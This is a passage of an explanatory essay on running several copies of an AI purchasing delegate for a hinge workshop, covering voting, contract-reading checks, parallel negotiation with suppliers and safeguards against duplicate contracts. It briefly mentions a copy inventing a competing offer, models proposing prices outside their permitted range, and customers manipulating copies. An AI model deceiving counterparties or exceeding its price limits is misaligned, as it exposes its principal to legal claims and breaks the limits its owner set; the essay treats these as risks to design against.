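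Liang and Xu recommend an automated profit check for the weaker models. They didn't test voting, but a correct calculation would stop an unprofitable deal even if every copy had made the same mistake. The check works when the costs and the range of likely demand are known, as they were in the simulation, but a workshop may have to estimate both.

A profit check also misses profitable deals with poor terms. Of the value lost relative to the best possible outcomes, 63% came from badly chosen terms in deals that were profitable for both sides, 24% from failed negotiations, and 12% from loss-making deals.

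Voting can't make up for missing instructions. Suppose a supplier offers the workshop a 3% discount for accepting delivery two weeks late, and the owner has never said how much a delay matters. Even a 5–0 vote to accept wouldn't establish whether the discount is worth the delay to the owner.

*Unanimously Acceptable Agreements for Negotiation Teams in Unpredictable Domains* (Sanchez-Anguix, Aydogan and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes preferences that can be inferred from the situation from those that can't. Any group of buyers will prefer a lower price, but no one can safely guess which city a group of travellers wants to visit. Each agent in the paper's model knows its own preferences, whereas copies of a delegate know only what their principal has told them. They can't safely guess how long a delay the principal would accept for a 3% discount.

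*DRIP-R*, a benchmark by Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026), shows how much a model's decisions can vary between runs when a rule is unclear. It uses Amazon's return policy, which lets customers return items in "unused condition" but doesn't fully define the term. AI agents dealt with simulated customers in cases that had several defensible outcomes, such as a full refund, a partial refund or a refusal. When the same model handled a case repeatedly, the share of the time that two runs reached the same outcome ranged from 28.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 69.5% for GPT-4.1.

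Some of this variation probably came from the simulated customer, who could also behave differently each time. Copies voting on a fixed file would probably agree more often. GPT-4.1's greater consistency doesn't mean it understood the retailer's wishes better, because the policy didn't settle these cases. The agents' assigned manner also affected the results. In all four models tested, agents told to be very helpful refused fewer returns than agents told to be direct.

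When Borkakoty and colleagues gave the agents an explicit rule for each ambiguity, ratings of how well the agents followed the policy rose by 0.26 points on a five-point scale. The workshop's owner could tell the copies to accept a delay of up to five working days if the price falls by at least 2%, and to ask about anything longer. The program can find gaps in the instructions by requiring each copy to quote the instruction that supports its vote. If the copies can't find a relevant instruction, the question should go to the owner even if the vote is 5–0.

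## Checking one copy's reading of contract terms against another's

Two copies may vote to accept a deal while disagreeing about what it would cost to cancel. The vote count doesn't show this disagreement, so before the vote the workshop should compare how its copies read the terms. The evidence on such comparisons comes from court cases, insurance scenarios, a benchmark of contract clauses and a company's work on regulations, not from deals that AI agents made.

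### A second reading or a review

The workshop can have two copies read the contract separately and let a program compare their reports. Or it can have one copy read the contract and another, in a new session, check that reading against the contract.

Comparing two copies' readings catches mistakes that vary from run to run, such as a skipped sentence, but not a misreading that both copies share. In the workshop's earlier mix of easy and hard deals, one copy gets a yes-or-no question wrong on 20% of deals. A second copy would contradict 46% of those mistakes, compared with 80% if errors were independent. It would also contradict about 12% of the first copy's correct answers, so the first copy would be right in half of their disagreements.

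A copy reviewing another's reading can look for the sentence that supports each claim and redo the arithmetic. But the first reading may steer the reviewer. If the first copy never mentions an exception in clause 17, the reviewer may not look for one. It may also approve a reasonable reading without noticing that another is just as reasonable. It is safest for the second copy to write its own reading before seeing the first.

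The reviewer needs a new session because everything a model has written in a conversation becomes part of its input, and that can affect its later answers. In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein examined how GPT-3.5 answered two questions in a row, first what "landscaping" ordinarily means and then whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts. The ratio of yes to no in the second answer rose by 33% if the first answer introduced its examples with "such as" instead of "including" or "for example". It fell by 30% if the first answer contained the phrase "ordinary meaning".

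A copy that checks its own reading in the same conversation is exposed to this kind of influence. That is a good reason to check in a new conversation, but it doesn't prove that models find their own errors more easily there. A direct test would be to give a model the same wrong reading of a contract twice, once in the conversation that produced it and once in a new one. Checking in the same conversation can still be useful. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's arithmetic experiment, copies improved when they saw only their own previous answers.

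### Making readings comparable

Two copies will rarely describe a clause in the same words, so the simplest way to compare their readings is to have each copy fill in a form with fixed questions: who pays, how much, when, under what condition, and which words in the contract support each answer. A program can then compare the forms line by line. This reveals disagreement only about the questions on the form, so the form should also include a question about what the clause leaves undecided.

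If the readings have to stay as free text, the program can group them by meaning, for example by asking a model whether each of two readings implies the other. "The workshop pays for finished hinges and unused steel" implies "The workshop pays for finished hinges", but the second doesn't imply the first, so they belong in separate groups.

A riskier way to compare two readings is to calculate a similarity score. A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. "The workshop may cancel after 1 March" and "The workshop may not cancel after 1 March" score 0.93 out of 1, although they have opposite meanings.

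Other scores use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. These scores depend on technical choices that few owners would notice. Grimmelmann and colleagues repeated a study that had used embeddings to ask whether "flood" in an insurance contract includes man-made floods. They varied two settings, using only reasonable values. Of the four combinations, one contradicted the appeals court's reading, one supported it, one was inconclusive and one failed the original study's quality check.

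### Five readings of a cancellation clause

Suppose the workshop orders its 4,000 hinges at €1.65 each, in four batches of 1,000. Clause 14 of the contract reads: "The buyer may cancel undelivered goods on 30 days' written notice. If production has begun, the buyer shall pay for those goods."

The first batch has arrived and the workshop has paid for it. The second is in production, and the supplier hasn't started the other two. All three remaining deliveries are more than 30 days away. The owner asks five copies what it would cost to cancel today.

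| Copy | Who may cancel | Notice | What the workshop must pay for | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buyer | 30 days | All undelivered hinges | €4,950 |
| 2 | Buyer | 30 days | The batch in production | €1,650 |
| 3 | Buyer | 30 days | The batch in production | €1,650 |
| 4 | Either party | 30 days | All undelivered hinges | €4,950 |
| 5 | Buyer | 30 days | Nothing | €0 |

Two of these answers are plain mistakes. Copy 4 can't quote any words that let the supplier cancel, and copy 5 has overlooked the second sentence. A reviewer that can see the clause would probably catch both.

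The split over payment is different because all four copies can quote the same sentence, though copies 1 and 4 disagree with copies 2 and 3. "If production has begun" may refer to the whole order or to each batch, so "those goods" may be 3,000 hinges or 1,000. A reviewer that saw only one of these readings might well approve it, because the text supports both. Running more copies would show which reading the model produces more often, but wouldn't make the clause clearer.

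All five copies agree on the notice period, but the clause also leaves open whether the workshop must pay for a batch that the supplier starts during the 30 days. The form had no line for this. The owner could propose a new second sentence: "The buyer shall pay only for batches whose production had begun when it gave notice." That would settle both points, one of which is worth €3,300.

### Choosing the most central reading

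Some systems pick one reading from several instead of showing where they differ. *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk* (Fang, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, HUMBR, developed at Meta. HUMBR scores the similarity of every pair of outputs, with a weight of about 0.6 on embeddings and 0.4 on ROUGE-L. It then selects the output with the highest average similarity to the rest, or none if that average falls below a threshold.

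They tested it on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, using eight outputs per question and no threshold. Five of the tasks involved reading contract clauses, for example to decide whether a clause supports, contradicts or doesn't address a statement. Two others required applying or recalling legal rules. Balanced accuracy gives each possible label equal weight, however common it is.

| Method | Contract clauses, accuracy | Contract clauses, balanced accuracy | Legal rules, exact match |
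|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at temperature 0 | 35.1% | 34.0% | 44.4% |
| A model picks the most consistent answer | 39.2% | 36.5% | 49.3% |
| HUMBR | 54.2% | 50.2% | 53.5% |
| Best of the eight, chosen with the answer key | 69.7% | 67.1% | 59.0% |

HUMBR clearly beat both baselines, but it still got almost half the contract questions wrong. On about 30% of them, none of the eight outputs was right, so no selection method could have picked a correct answer. The outputs also came from two different models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini-2.0-Flash, so the results may not apply to copies of one delegate.

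The comparison also doesn't include a plain vote count as a baseline. The prompt for at least one of the contract tasks asked for a one-word answer, and the most central one-word answer is usually the most common one. HUMBR's advantage over the second baseline may therefore show mainly that a program counts votes better than a language model does.

Meta also uses HUMBR to draft explanations of regulations for its engineers, with 16 outputs from four models. In a blind comparison, legal experts preferred its drafts to human ones in 30 of the 37 cases on which both experts agreed. The experts judged passages in isolation, which put human drafters at a disadvantage because they often define a term once and don't repeat the definition.

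For a clause like clause 14, choosing the most central reading would discard the disagreement that the owner needs to see. The threshold helps only if the readings differ enough in wording or embedding to lower the score.

### Answers that change with repetition or wording

A model can contradict itself when asked an identical question again, as three models did on the split appeals cases in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study. OpenAI's o1 wrote the case summaries used in the questions. Each had three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed.

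The outcome of one case depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary. All three models sometimes found that it did and sometimes that it didn't. Like clause 14, the legal standard is vague enough to allow either answer.

A model can also give steady answers to one wording of a question and the opposite answers to another. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (*Not ready for the bench*, 2025) tested this with 138 scenarios based on real insurance contracts. In one, a car accident damages a driver's satellite navigation system, and the question is whether the system counts as an "accessory" under the policy. They put nine versions of each question to 15 models. Some versions reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", some asked whether the driver was not covered, and some asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement.

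Of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, only 9 produced the same judgment in all nine versions. GPT-4 was steadier than most, giving the same judgment in at least seven versions for 125 of the 138 scenarios. About two thirds of the minority answers came from four versions, three of which asked about disagreement or included a negation. Even without those four, only about a third of combinations produced unanimous judgments.

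The models were also poor at predicting how people read the policies. About 30 people had judged each scenario in an earlier study. With its best wording and a cut-off fitted to the human answers, GPT-4 matched the majority 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". Most of the other models did much worse than GPT-4.

None of the 15 was a reasoning model, and they had to answer without first working through the policy. Current delegates would probably be more consistent. Some failures may also reflect trouble with negation more than with insurance terms.

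Asking every copy the same question in the same words can't detect this kind of instability, because all of them may agree on an answer that a different wording would reverse. The workshop could ask half its copies whether clause 9 allows a price above €1.80 and the other half whether it keeps the price at or below €1.80. A program would then convert the answers to the same form and flag any conflict. The questions should avoid double negatives, which could create conflicts that have nothing to do with the contract.

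### Judge Newsom's queries

Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, has argued that repeated answers from AI models can help courts decide what words mean. He first suggested this in an opinion in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, which the Eleventh Circuit decided in May 2024. The parties disagreed over whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline. Newsom found that dictionaries didn't settle the matter and had a clerk ask ChatGPT, which answered that such work could be landscaping.

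Newsom went further in *United States v. Deleon*, which the Eleventh Circuit (2024) decided that September. A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, and the robber's sentence depended on whether this meant the cashier was "physically restrained". Newsom asked Claude what the phrase ordinarily means, then asked again and got a slightly different answer. The earlier conversation might have influenced the second answer, so he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each, starting a new chat every time. The 30 answers varied in length and examples, but nearly all described restraint by bodily force or a physical object.

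Newsom's argument rests on the common interpretive rule that words in legal texts have their ordinary meaning unless something indicates otherwise. Models learn from an enormous range of everyday writing, and they can explain phrases that no dictionary defines, such as "physically restrained". Small differences between answers didn't trouble him, because answers to a public survey would also vary around a common core. He proposed models as an aid alongside dictionaries and other tools, not as a replacement for judges.

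The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman make a broader case for using models to interpret contracts, which Grimmelmann and colleagues summarise and then criticise. Arbel and Hoffman argue that a model can read the whole agreement and related documents at little cost, while litigation over a contract's meaning is expensive. If courts accepted the method, parties might also be able to predict a ruling and settle out of court.

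Grimmelmann and colleagues object first that the answers depend on details that should be irrelevant. They asked GPT-3.5 Newsom's landscaping questions 1,000 times. With his wording, it answered yes 12.4% of the time and no 7.8%, and was noncommittal the rest of the time. With the more casual "whats landscaping mean?" and a similar follow-up, it answered yes 6.6% of the time and no 42.4%.

They also revisited one of Arbel and Hoffman's examples, a prenuptial agreement that counted the years of marriage up to the date when one spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed twice. The original model gave the second date a probability of 94.72% and the first 0.68%, but a later model from the same company favoured the first by more than two to one. When they made the question multiple-choice, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet picked option A more than 90% of the time, whichever date was listed as A.

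They also object that even perfectly consistent answers might not measure ordinary meaning. Asking one model ten times is more like asking one person ten times than asking ten people. The only way to find out whether the model's answers match public usage is to compare them with an outside standard. When Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams compared GPT-3.5's answers with a survey of 2,800 people, the answers differed significantly from the survey under three of their four methods of asking.

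The evidence of inconsistency comes from models of 2023 and 2024, so we can infer little from it about how consistent newer ones are. The second objection is stronger, because a better model could be consistent and still read a term differently from the public. Grimmelmann and colleagues accept that careful testing might one day justify some version of the method. The workshop needs less than a court does, since it only wants to know which clauses to examine more closely before it signs.

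### Ambiguous clause or unreliable reader

When copies disagree, the clause may be ambiguous or the model may be misreading it. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study, much of the inconsistency was specific to individual models. All three models gave inconsistent answers to the same 24 of the 500 questions, about twice the 11.5 expected by chance, but their consistency on each question was only weakly correlated between models (0.12 to 0.18). The correlations might have been higher if the study had included easy questions as well as hard ones.

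The owner can try to separate the two causes by rewriting clause 14 in two clear versions. In one, the workshop must pay for all undelivered hinges once production of any batch has begun. In the other, it must pay only for those in batches already in production. If fresh copies read both versions correctly every time, the original wording probably caused the split. If they still disagree, the model reads this kind of clause unreliably, and the owner should use a better model or ask a lawyer.

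Agreement between copies is a poor guide to how a court would rule. Claude 3.5 named the same winner all 20 times on 89.4% of the appeals questions, but only 52.9% of all its answers matched the court's decision. Even if all its answers to the other questions were wrong, its unanimous answers matched the court at most about 59% of the time. The cases had divided the judges, and the summaries gave both sides equally strong arguments, so no reader could have done very well. Unanimous readings of a clear clause should be right far more often.

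Courts also consider material that the copies may not have. In *Deleon*, the models' answers suggested that a physical restraint was needed, but earlier decisions required the Eleventh Circuit to rule that pointing a gun was enough. Newsom voted with the other judges, although he thought those decisions were wrong. In another opinion in the case, a colleague counted at least five other federal appeals courts that required something more physical and four that didn't, so the answer depended partly on where the robbery took place.

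In *Snell*, the court relied on the contractor's insurance application and never decided what "landscaping" means. The contractor had stated there that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment, and Alabama law made the application part of the policy. A copy that had read only the policy would have missed that statement, much as the models tested on Colombian law got questions wrong about a resolution they hadn't seen. The workshop should therefore give its copies the order form, the supplier's general terms and any emails the contract refers to, and ask a lawyer which country's law applies.

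## Negotiating with many counterparties at once

Copies that vote or cross-check all study the same document, but copies that negotiate in parallel can each bring back new information. A copy that writes to a hinge maker in Porto may get a price that no number of copies could have worked out from a Brno supplier's offer. The benefit comes from searching among suppliers rather than from averaging out mistakes. Evidence on the size of this benefit comes from a mathematical model and simulated negotiations, not from real purchases by copies of a delegate.

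Suppose each hinge maker has a lowest price it would accept, equally likely to lie anywhere between €1.40 and €1.90, and a copy can always bargain its supplier down to that price. With n suppliers, the best price averages

€1.40 + €0.50/(n + 1).

The workshop pays an average of €1.65 per hinge with one supplier, €1.48 with five and €1.45 with ten. Adding a second supplier saves about 8 cents per hinge on average, but adding a tenth saves only half a cent.

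An offer in one thread also helps in the others, because it can improve the workshop's outside option, which is the best result the workshop can get by walking away. Once the supplier in Brno has offered €1.58 in writing, the copy writing to Porto can turn down anything higher, provided it knows about the offer. Copies that negotiate in parallel should therefore share what they learn, whereas copies that vote should not.

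Picking the lowest offer won't reveal an error that all the copies share, such as giving in too early, which makes every offer too high. It also favours offers that a copy has misread as cheaper than they are. Suppose four suppliers quote €1.60 including delivery, and a fifth quotes €1.55 plus €0.15 for delivery. If the copy negotiating with the fifth overlooks the delivery charge, the most expensive offer will look like the cheapest. The more threads there are, the more likely it is that a misread offer wins, so the workshop should have fresh copies cross-check the winning offer.

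### How threads depend on one another

Researchers call this arrangement one-to-many negotiation. *A Survey on One-To-Many Negotiation* (Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag, 2025) reviews 22 papers, most of them about software agents that exchange structured offers instead of free text. It groups the papers by how the value of one deal depends on the others.

In about half the papers, the buyer needs only one deal, as the workshop does if a single supplier will make all 4,000 hinges. The threads are then alternatives, and they affect one another mainly through the buyer's target. Once one thread produces an acceptable deal, the others are worth continuing only if they can beat it.

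In the other half, the buyer combines several deals, and the threads depend more closely on each other. If the workshop splits its order, the quantities have to add up to 4,000. A budget for the whole order also links the threads, because an expensive deal in one leaves less money for the rest. *Multi-deal Negotiation* (Baarslag, 2024) suggests merging partial offers by adding the quantities, averaging the prices by quantity and taking the latest delivery date. For example, 1,500 hinges at €1.60 in three weeks and 2,500 at €1.52 in five weeks amount to 4,000 hinges at €1.55, complete in five weeks.

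Many systems use a coordinator, a program that tracks the overall goal and gives each thread a target. This works well when the value of each deal doesn't depend on the others. The coordinator can then give each copy a target price, and the copy can bargain as it would with a single supplier. But suppose the workshop also needs screws that fit the hinges. The coordinator can't value a cheap offer for screws until the hinges are chosen, so it can't set a sensible target for the screws alone.

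Threads also depend on one another because of the rules for when a deal becomes binding. If a supplier's acceptance binds both sides immediately, a buyer can't safely offer to buy the same order from two suppliers. About a third of the protocols in the survey solve this by making a deal final only once the buyer confirms the supplier's acceptance. About 40% let a party withdraw from a deal, sometimes for a fee.

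Nguyen and Jennings (2004), in *Reasoning about commitments in multiple concurrent negotiations*, took the second approach. Their buyer looks for a single service provider. It can secure an intermediate deal with one provider while it keeps bargaining with the rest. A component called a commitment manager decides when to commit and when to withdraw.

A withdrawal fee sets the threshold for switching suppliers. Suppose the workshop has a deal with Brno at €1.62 per hinge and can withdraw for €200. The fee comes to 5 cents per hinge on an order of 4,000, so Porto has to offer less than €1.57 to make switching worthwhile. If withdrawal is free, the workshop can commit early and keep looking, but suppliers have good reason to refuse such terms. In the surveyed papers where a buyer can first secure everything it needs and then look for better deals, withdrawing always costs the buyer something.

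### The expected profit from one purchase

A buyer that can run as many copies as it likes must choose how many sellers to contact and what price cap to give the copies. *Parallelism or Concession?* (Xu and Zhu, 2026) shows that the buyer should choose the two together. In the paper's model, a buyer has one order to fill and time for only one round of negotiations. All negotiations start at once with the same cap, and each seller accepts if the cap is at or above the lowest price it would take.

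Let n be the number of threads, b the cap and a the chance that any one seller accepts at that cap. If sellers decide independently, all of them refuse with probability (1 − a)ⁿ, so the buyer finds at least one with probability

S = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

On average, na sellers accept. The buyer needs only one, so the expected number of surplus acceptances is na − S.

Four amounts then determine the expected profit. A filled order is worth V to the buyer before it pays the seller. Failing to fill it costs L, which might be a penalty owed to a customer. Each thread costs t, and each surplus acceptance costs d, for example in cancellation work or a damaged relationship with a seller. Expected profit is therefore

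(V − b)S − L(1 − S) − tn − d(na − S).

Xu and Zhu measure money in units of the average seller's lowest acceptable price. Their reference market has 20 sellers, whose lowest acceptable prices are spread evenly between about 0.48 and 1.52. A filled order is worth 1.4, failure costs 0.2, each thread costs 0.01 and each surplus acceptance costs 0.05. The table gives the best cap for four numbers of threads.

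| Threads | Best cap | Each seller accepts | At least one accepts | Two or more accept | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.040 | 53.9% | 53.9% | 0% | 0.092 |
| 5 | 0.782 | 29.0% | 82.0% | 45% | 0.389 |
| 13 | 0.648 | 16.1% | 89.8% | 64% | 0.465 |
| 20 | 0.602 | 11.7% | 91.8% | 70% | 0.444 |

Thirteen threads are best. If the average seller wanted at least €5,000 for the order, the cap would be €3,240 and the expected profit about €2,325, compared with €460 from a single thread. Real bargaining would probably earn more than these estimates, because the model assumes that the buyer always pays the cap, even to a seller who would have taken less.

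Each further thread adds less because it matters only if all the others fail. With n threads already running, an extra one rescues the order with probability a(1 − a)ⁿ. At a fixed cap, it changes expected profit by

(V + L + d − b) · a(1 − a)ⁿ − t − da.

The first term shrinks by the same proportion with each added thread, about 16% here, while the costs at the end stay the same. At the cap of 0.648, the second thread adds 0.117 and the seventh adds 0.038. The 13th adds less than 0.002, and a 14th would lose about the same amount.

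More threads also justify a lower cap. A higher cap helps fill the order only when every seller would otherwise refuse, but the buyer pays the higher price every time it buys. With one thread, refusal is common enough to make a generous cap worth the higher price, but with 13, the buyer can expect one seller to accept even if most refuse.

Adding threads without lowering the cap can turn a profit into a loss. If the buyer ran 13 threads at 1.040, the best cap for a single thread, it would almost certainly find a seller. But about seven sellers would accept on average, and the buyer would lose 0.07 per order.

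The cost of each thread matters as much as the number of sellers. Xu and Zhu find that the buyer should contact all 20 sellers when a thread costs 0.001 instead of 0.01, but only four when it costs 0.06. Running a copy takes little computing, but a thread also takes up a seller's time. A workshop that asks 20 suppliers for detailed quotes on every small order may stop getting replies. Xu and Zhu recommend including sellers' attention in the cost of a thread and limiting how often an agent may contact each seller.

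### How much simpler rules lose

Xu and Zhu tested how much the joint choice matters by comparing it with four simpler rules in 1,944 market configurations. The configurations varied in the number of sellers (1 to 50), the spread of sellers' prices, the value of the order and the three costs. The second column of the table shows how much more total profit each rule earned than cancelling every order immediately, as a share of the amount the best policy earned.

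| Rule | Share of the best policy's gain | Configurations within 1% of the best | Average threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best number of threads and best cap | 100% | 100% | 7.1 |
| Contact every seller, best cap for that number | 85.7% | 62.8% | 10.5 |
| Cap at the average seller's lowest price, best number of threads | 72.7% | 8.5% | 3.0 |
| One thread, best cap | 61.4% | 28.8% | 1.0 |
| Cap that 80% of sellers would accept, best number of threads | 44.0% | 3.6% | 1.2 |

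The best policy must do at least as well as the other rules, since it can choose anything they can, so the sizes of the gaps are more informative than the ranking. An owner who contacts every seller but adjusts the cap gets most of the gain, while one who sets a generous cap to be sure of a deal loses more than half of it. These figures are averages over a grid of invented markets, and nobody knows how common each kind of market is in practice.

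Parallel search helps most when sellers' prices vary widely. On average, a single thread earned 0.016 less than the best policy with the smallest price spread in the grid, and 0.300 less with the largest. If every hinge maker charges roughly the same, the workshop gains little from contacting more of them.

The buyer also needs to know how likely sellers are to accept at each price. In one test, Xu and Zhu estimated this from a sample of the lowest prices sellers would accept, in a slightly more varied market where the best policy earns 0.519. Policies based on 25 of these prices earned 0.069 less on average, and those based on 1,000 earned 0.003 less. Real buyers have a harder task, because their records show whether a seller accepted an offer but not the lowest price the seller would have accepted.

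Correlated sellers caused a much larger loss. All hinge makers buy steel, so when steel is expensive, they may all refuse a low price. Xu and Zhu tested this in the same market, where the best plan for independent sellers uses 14 threads at a cap of 0.577. They gave the sellers a shared hidden factor with a correlation of 0.7, without changing each seller's chance of accepting. The plan's expected profit fell from 0.519 to 0.042. Their formula implies that the chance of finding any seller fell from 90% to about 45%.

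A single thread would have done better than that, earning 0.090 with or without the correlation because it depends on only one seller. Replanning to account for the correlation raised profit to 0.169, with just 4 threads and a higher cap of about 0.83. Correlation between sellers limits parallel search much as correlation between copies limits voting. To keep its threads from failing together, the workshop should contact suppliers with different sources of steel, or in different countries, before it contacts more suppliers of the same kind.

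The model also applies only when there is no time for a second attempt. Xu and Zhu point out that if a buyer can retry immediately and at almost no cost, contacting sellers one after another does at least as well as contacting them all at once. The buyer can stop at the first acceptance, so it pays for fewer threads and never has duplicates. In the reference market, approaching the same 13 sellers in turn at the same cap would take 5.6 threads on average and earn about 0.60 instead of 0.465. A workshop with a month to spare could write to three suppliers at a time and start a new batch only if it isn't satisfied.

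Everything in this model is simulated. No language model took part, and the sellers could not bargain, respond to the buyer's tactics or remember earlier orders. The results show how thread count and price cap are related, but the specific numbers shouldn't guide a real purchase.

### Experiments with language models

*AgenticPay* (Liu, Gu and Song, 2026) tested whether language models bargain better in parallel or one negotiation at a time. AgenticPay is a benchmark of simulated deals for things like used cars, software subscriptions and raw materials. Its current version has 160 tasks, but the comparison comes from the first version, which has 111. In that version, the same model plays both sides, and the buyer's score rewards reaching a deal, getting a low price and finishing quickly.

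| Model | Buyer's score, one at a time | Buyer's score, in parallel | Deals reached, one at a time | Deals reached, in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.5 | 56.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.6 | 61.9 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.3 | 51.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.0 | 42.0 | 67% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8 | 22.2 | 42% | 58% |

The three strong models did slightly worse in parallel, and the two weak ones did better, mostly because they reached more deals. Llama proposed prices outside its permitted range in 17% of parallel negotiations, up from 8%. These results are weak evidence because the percentages are consistent with only 12 tasks in each mode, which would mean Llama's violations rose from one task to two.

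The parallel mode in AgenticPay also differs from running copies, because one agent has to track all the negotiations. Separate copies would each follow a single conversation. This might avoid some of the confusion, but each copy would know less about the other offers.

More sellers didn't clearly help the buyers either. In the first version's tasks, all five models scored lower as a buyer facing several sellers than as a buyer facing one. The drop ranged from 0.6 points for GPT-5.2 to 11.7 for Qwen3-14B. The tasks differed and each ran only once, so the small drops may mean nothing, but buyers didn't gain the advantage one would expect from being able to turn to other sellers. In the current version, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also scored lower overall in multi-sided markets (40.6) than in two-party negotiations (47.3).

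Training can improve a model a great deal. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open-weight model, to sell one product while negotiating with three simulated buyers. The buyers kept their budgets secret. One budget was low, one was medium and one was at or above the list price. All three buyers opened with similarly low offers, so the seller couldn't tell at first which had the most to spend. The seller could send seven messages in total and at most three to any one buyer.

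The seller's reward was the fraction of the gap between its cost and the list price that it captured. It received 0 for ending without a deal and −1 for breaking the rules, for example by offering to sell below cost. During training, the model first learned to stop selling at a loss, then to close more deals, and only later to find the richest buyer and hold out for a high price.

On 128 new products, the trained model earned an average reward of 0.580, compared with −0.151 before training and 0.123 for GPT-5.1 with high reasoning, the best of the untrained models. The trained model sold to the buyer with the largest budget in 99.5% of its deals. GPT-5.1 wrote to nearly all the buyers but sold to the one with the largest budget in only 38.2% of its deals, barely better than picking a buyer at random.

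In one case, a pushchair organiser cost the seller $18.75 and had a list price of $34.99. The untrained model wrote to only one of the three buyers and sold for $19.00. The trained model quoted the list price to all three and tracked how their offers changed. It then focused on the buyer whose offer had risen from $10.45 to $18.00, and sold to that buyer for $32.50.

The trained model's advantage was smaller in a test with five buyers, more varied budgets and no control over opening offers, where it earned 0.540 and GPT-5.1 earned 0.400. The richest buyer was easier to find in this test because that buyer made the highest opening offer 63.7% of the time. GPT-5.1 closed more deals (95.1% compared with 70.7%), but on much worse terms.

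Liu and colleagues trained one agent that could see every conversation, not a group of copies, and it was selling instead of buying. The limit on messages made its task hard. Copies would largely remove that limit, because the workshop could give every supplier a full conversation, but the coordinator would still have to compare the conversations and decide which supplier has more room to lower its price.

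According to Liu and colleagues, who cite a 2022 article by Van Hoek and colleagues, Walmart uses automated systems to make binding contracts with thousands of its smaller suppliers, more than its purchasing staff could handle. They also mention tools that help sellers on Facebook Marketplace respond to several buyers at once. Walmart's example shows that a large company will let software conclude contracts. It is weaker evidence for competitive search, in which one supplier's offer is used to improve another's, because thousands of small suppliers probably provide mostly different goods. In that case, the main benefit is that Walmart can hold negotiations that its employees had no time for.

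### Preventing duplicate purchases

In the reference market, at least two sellers accept in 64% of orders, so a buyer that contacts many sellers should expect multiple acceptances. Whether these cause a problem depends on what an acceptance commits the buyer to. Baarslag suggests a double-accept rule, under which a deal needs a second acceptance before it is binding. The workshop can then collect several acceptances and confirm only one.

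Xu and Zhu separate bargaining from signing. The copies write the messages, but ordinary software checks every proposed price against the cap before sending it, and a commitment manager completes at most one transaction. If the cap is €1.80 per hinge, a copy that a supplier has talked into paying €1.95 still can't offer that price.

For the workshop, this means adding a shared record of the order to the single signing process it already uses for votes. Each copy enters the offers it receives in the record, with their terms and expiry dates. When the owner or a program has chosen an offer, the signing process does the following:

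1. It changes the order's status from "open" to "signing", and stops if the status was anything but "open".
2. It checks the offer as it would after a vote, and also checks the price against the cap.
3. It sends one acceptance, with a unique order number.
4. When the supplier confirms, it changes the status to "filled" and tells the other copies to end their negotiations.

Checking and changing the status has to be one indivisible operation. Otherwise, two requests that arrive in the same second could both go ahead because the order was still open when each was checked. The order number protects against a different error, in which the process sends the same acceptance twice and the supplier books two orders.

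The hardest case is an acceptance that gets no reply. The supplier may have received it and started production, or it may never have arrived. If the process stops waiting after an hour and accepts another offer, the workshop may end up with 8,000 hinges. The order should stay in the "signing" state until the supplier answers or a person settles the matter by phone. Delays on the seller's side are one reason Xu and Zhu keep a cost for duplicates in their model even though it has a commitment manager.

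A shared record also makes it easier for copies to bargain honestly. A copy should tell Porto about a competing offer only if the record contains one. Inventing an offer may expose the workshop to a claim of misrepresentation. The owner can limit which details each copy sees to protect sensitive ones, since a copy can't reveal a price it hasn't seen.

### If two copies both accept

If two copies accept offers from different suppliers, the workshop probably has two contracts, because in most legal systems accepting a firm offer creates a binding contract. The owner's intention to buy only once doesn't change this if the suppliers had no reason to know about it. The contracts are usually binding even if software sent the messages. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person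 reviewed its terms.

A buyer also has little time to withdraw an acceptance. Under the United Nations convention on international sales contracts, which covers many purchases between businesses in different countries, the withdrawal must arrive before the acceptance or at the same time, and this is almost impossible by email.

The workshop could then keep both orders, pay one supplier to agree to cancel, or break one contract and owe damages. Damages are generally meant to put the supplier where it would have been if the workshop had kept its promise. If Porto had a contract at €1.65 and can resell the hinges at €1.50, it has lost €600 on 4,000 hinges, plus the cost of finding another customer. If it made the hinges to the workshop's own design, it may be unable to resell them, and the damages could approach the full price. A supplier with spare capacity may claim the profit on the lost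 sale, because it could have served both customers.

Duplicate contracts can arise even if no copy accepts an offer. If five copies each send a different supplier a firm offer to buy 4,000 hinges, each supplier can create a contract by accepting, and a rule that only one process may sign won't prevent it. The copies should therefore ask for quotations instead of making firm offers. Their messages should state that the workshop is negotiating with several suppliers and that only a purchase order from its signing process creates a contract. The exact wording depends on the applicable law, so a lawyer should check it once before the copies use it in every thread.

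## What a counterparty can gain from facing many copies

A counterparty can open conversations with many copies and keep the most generous result if the copies differ in how much they concede. When the copies are alike, a message that misleads one will probably mislead the rest, including every copy that votes on the deal. The evidence comes from simulated shops and negotiations, a small market among Anthropic employees and a puzzle about picking numbers. No one appears to have measured what a counterparty gains by repeatedly approaching copies of the same delegate.

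### Keeping the most generous result

Suppose the workshop also sells cabinets through a delegate, and a separate copy answers each enquiry. On a €1,000 cabinet, the copies give an average discount of 8%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between conversations. A customer who asks once can expect about €80 off. Another customer asks ten times from different email addresses and accepts only the best offer.

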